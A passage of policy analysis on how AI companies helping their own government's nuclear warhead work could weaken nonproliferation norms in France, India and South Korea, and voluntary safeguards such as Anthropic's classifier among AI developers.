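Such a deal would mean different things in different countries. France designs its own warheads and has a major AI company, Mistral. If Mistral helped French warhead designers, that would be weak evidence of a damaged norm, because France is a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT and hardly needs an American example. India has nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty. Its government might find the example more useful, particularly if managers at an Indian company could tell reluctant engineers that OpenAI had done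 similar work.

South Korea also has capable AI companies, but as a non-nuclear member of the NPT it may not make nuclear weapons, whoever supplies the software. The American partnerships wouldn't give it a legal excuse to do so. They might make a South Korean company more willing to help if the government had already decided to break or leave the treaty, but by then the company's willingness would be a fairly minor concern.

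The example could do more damage to voluntary rules among AI companies. Anthropic hopes other developers will adopt safeguards like its classifier. A foreign company might reply that American companies make exceptions for their own government and that it intends to do the same. It could still screen its public chatbot, since it has no more reason than Anthropic to help a stranger build a bomb. But American companies would have a much harder time persuading it to refuse warhead work for its own government.
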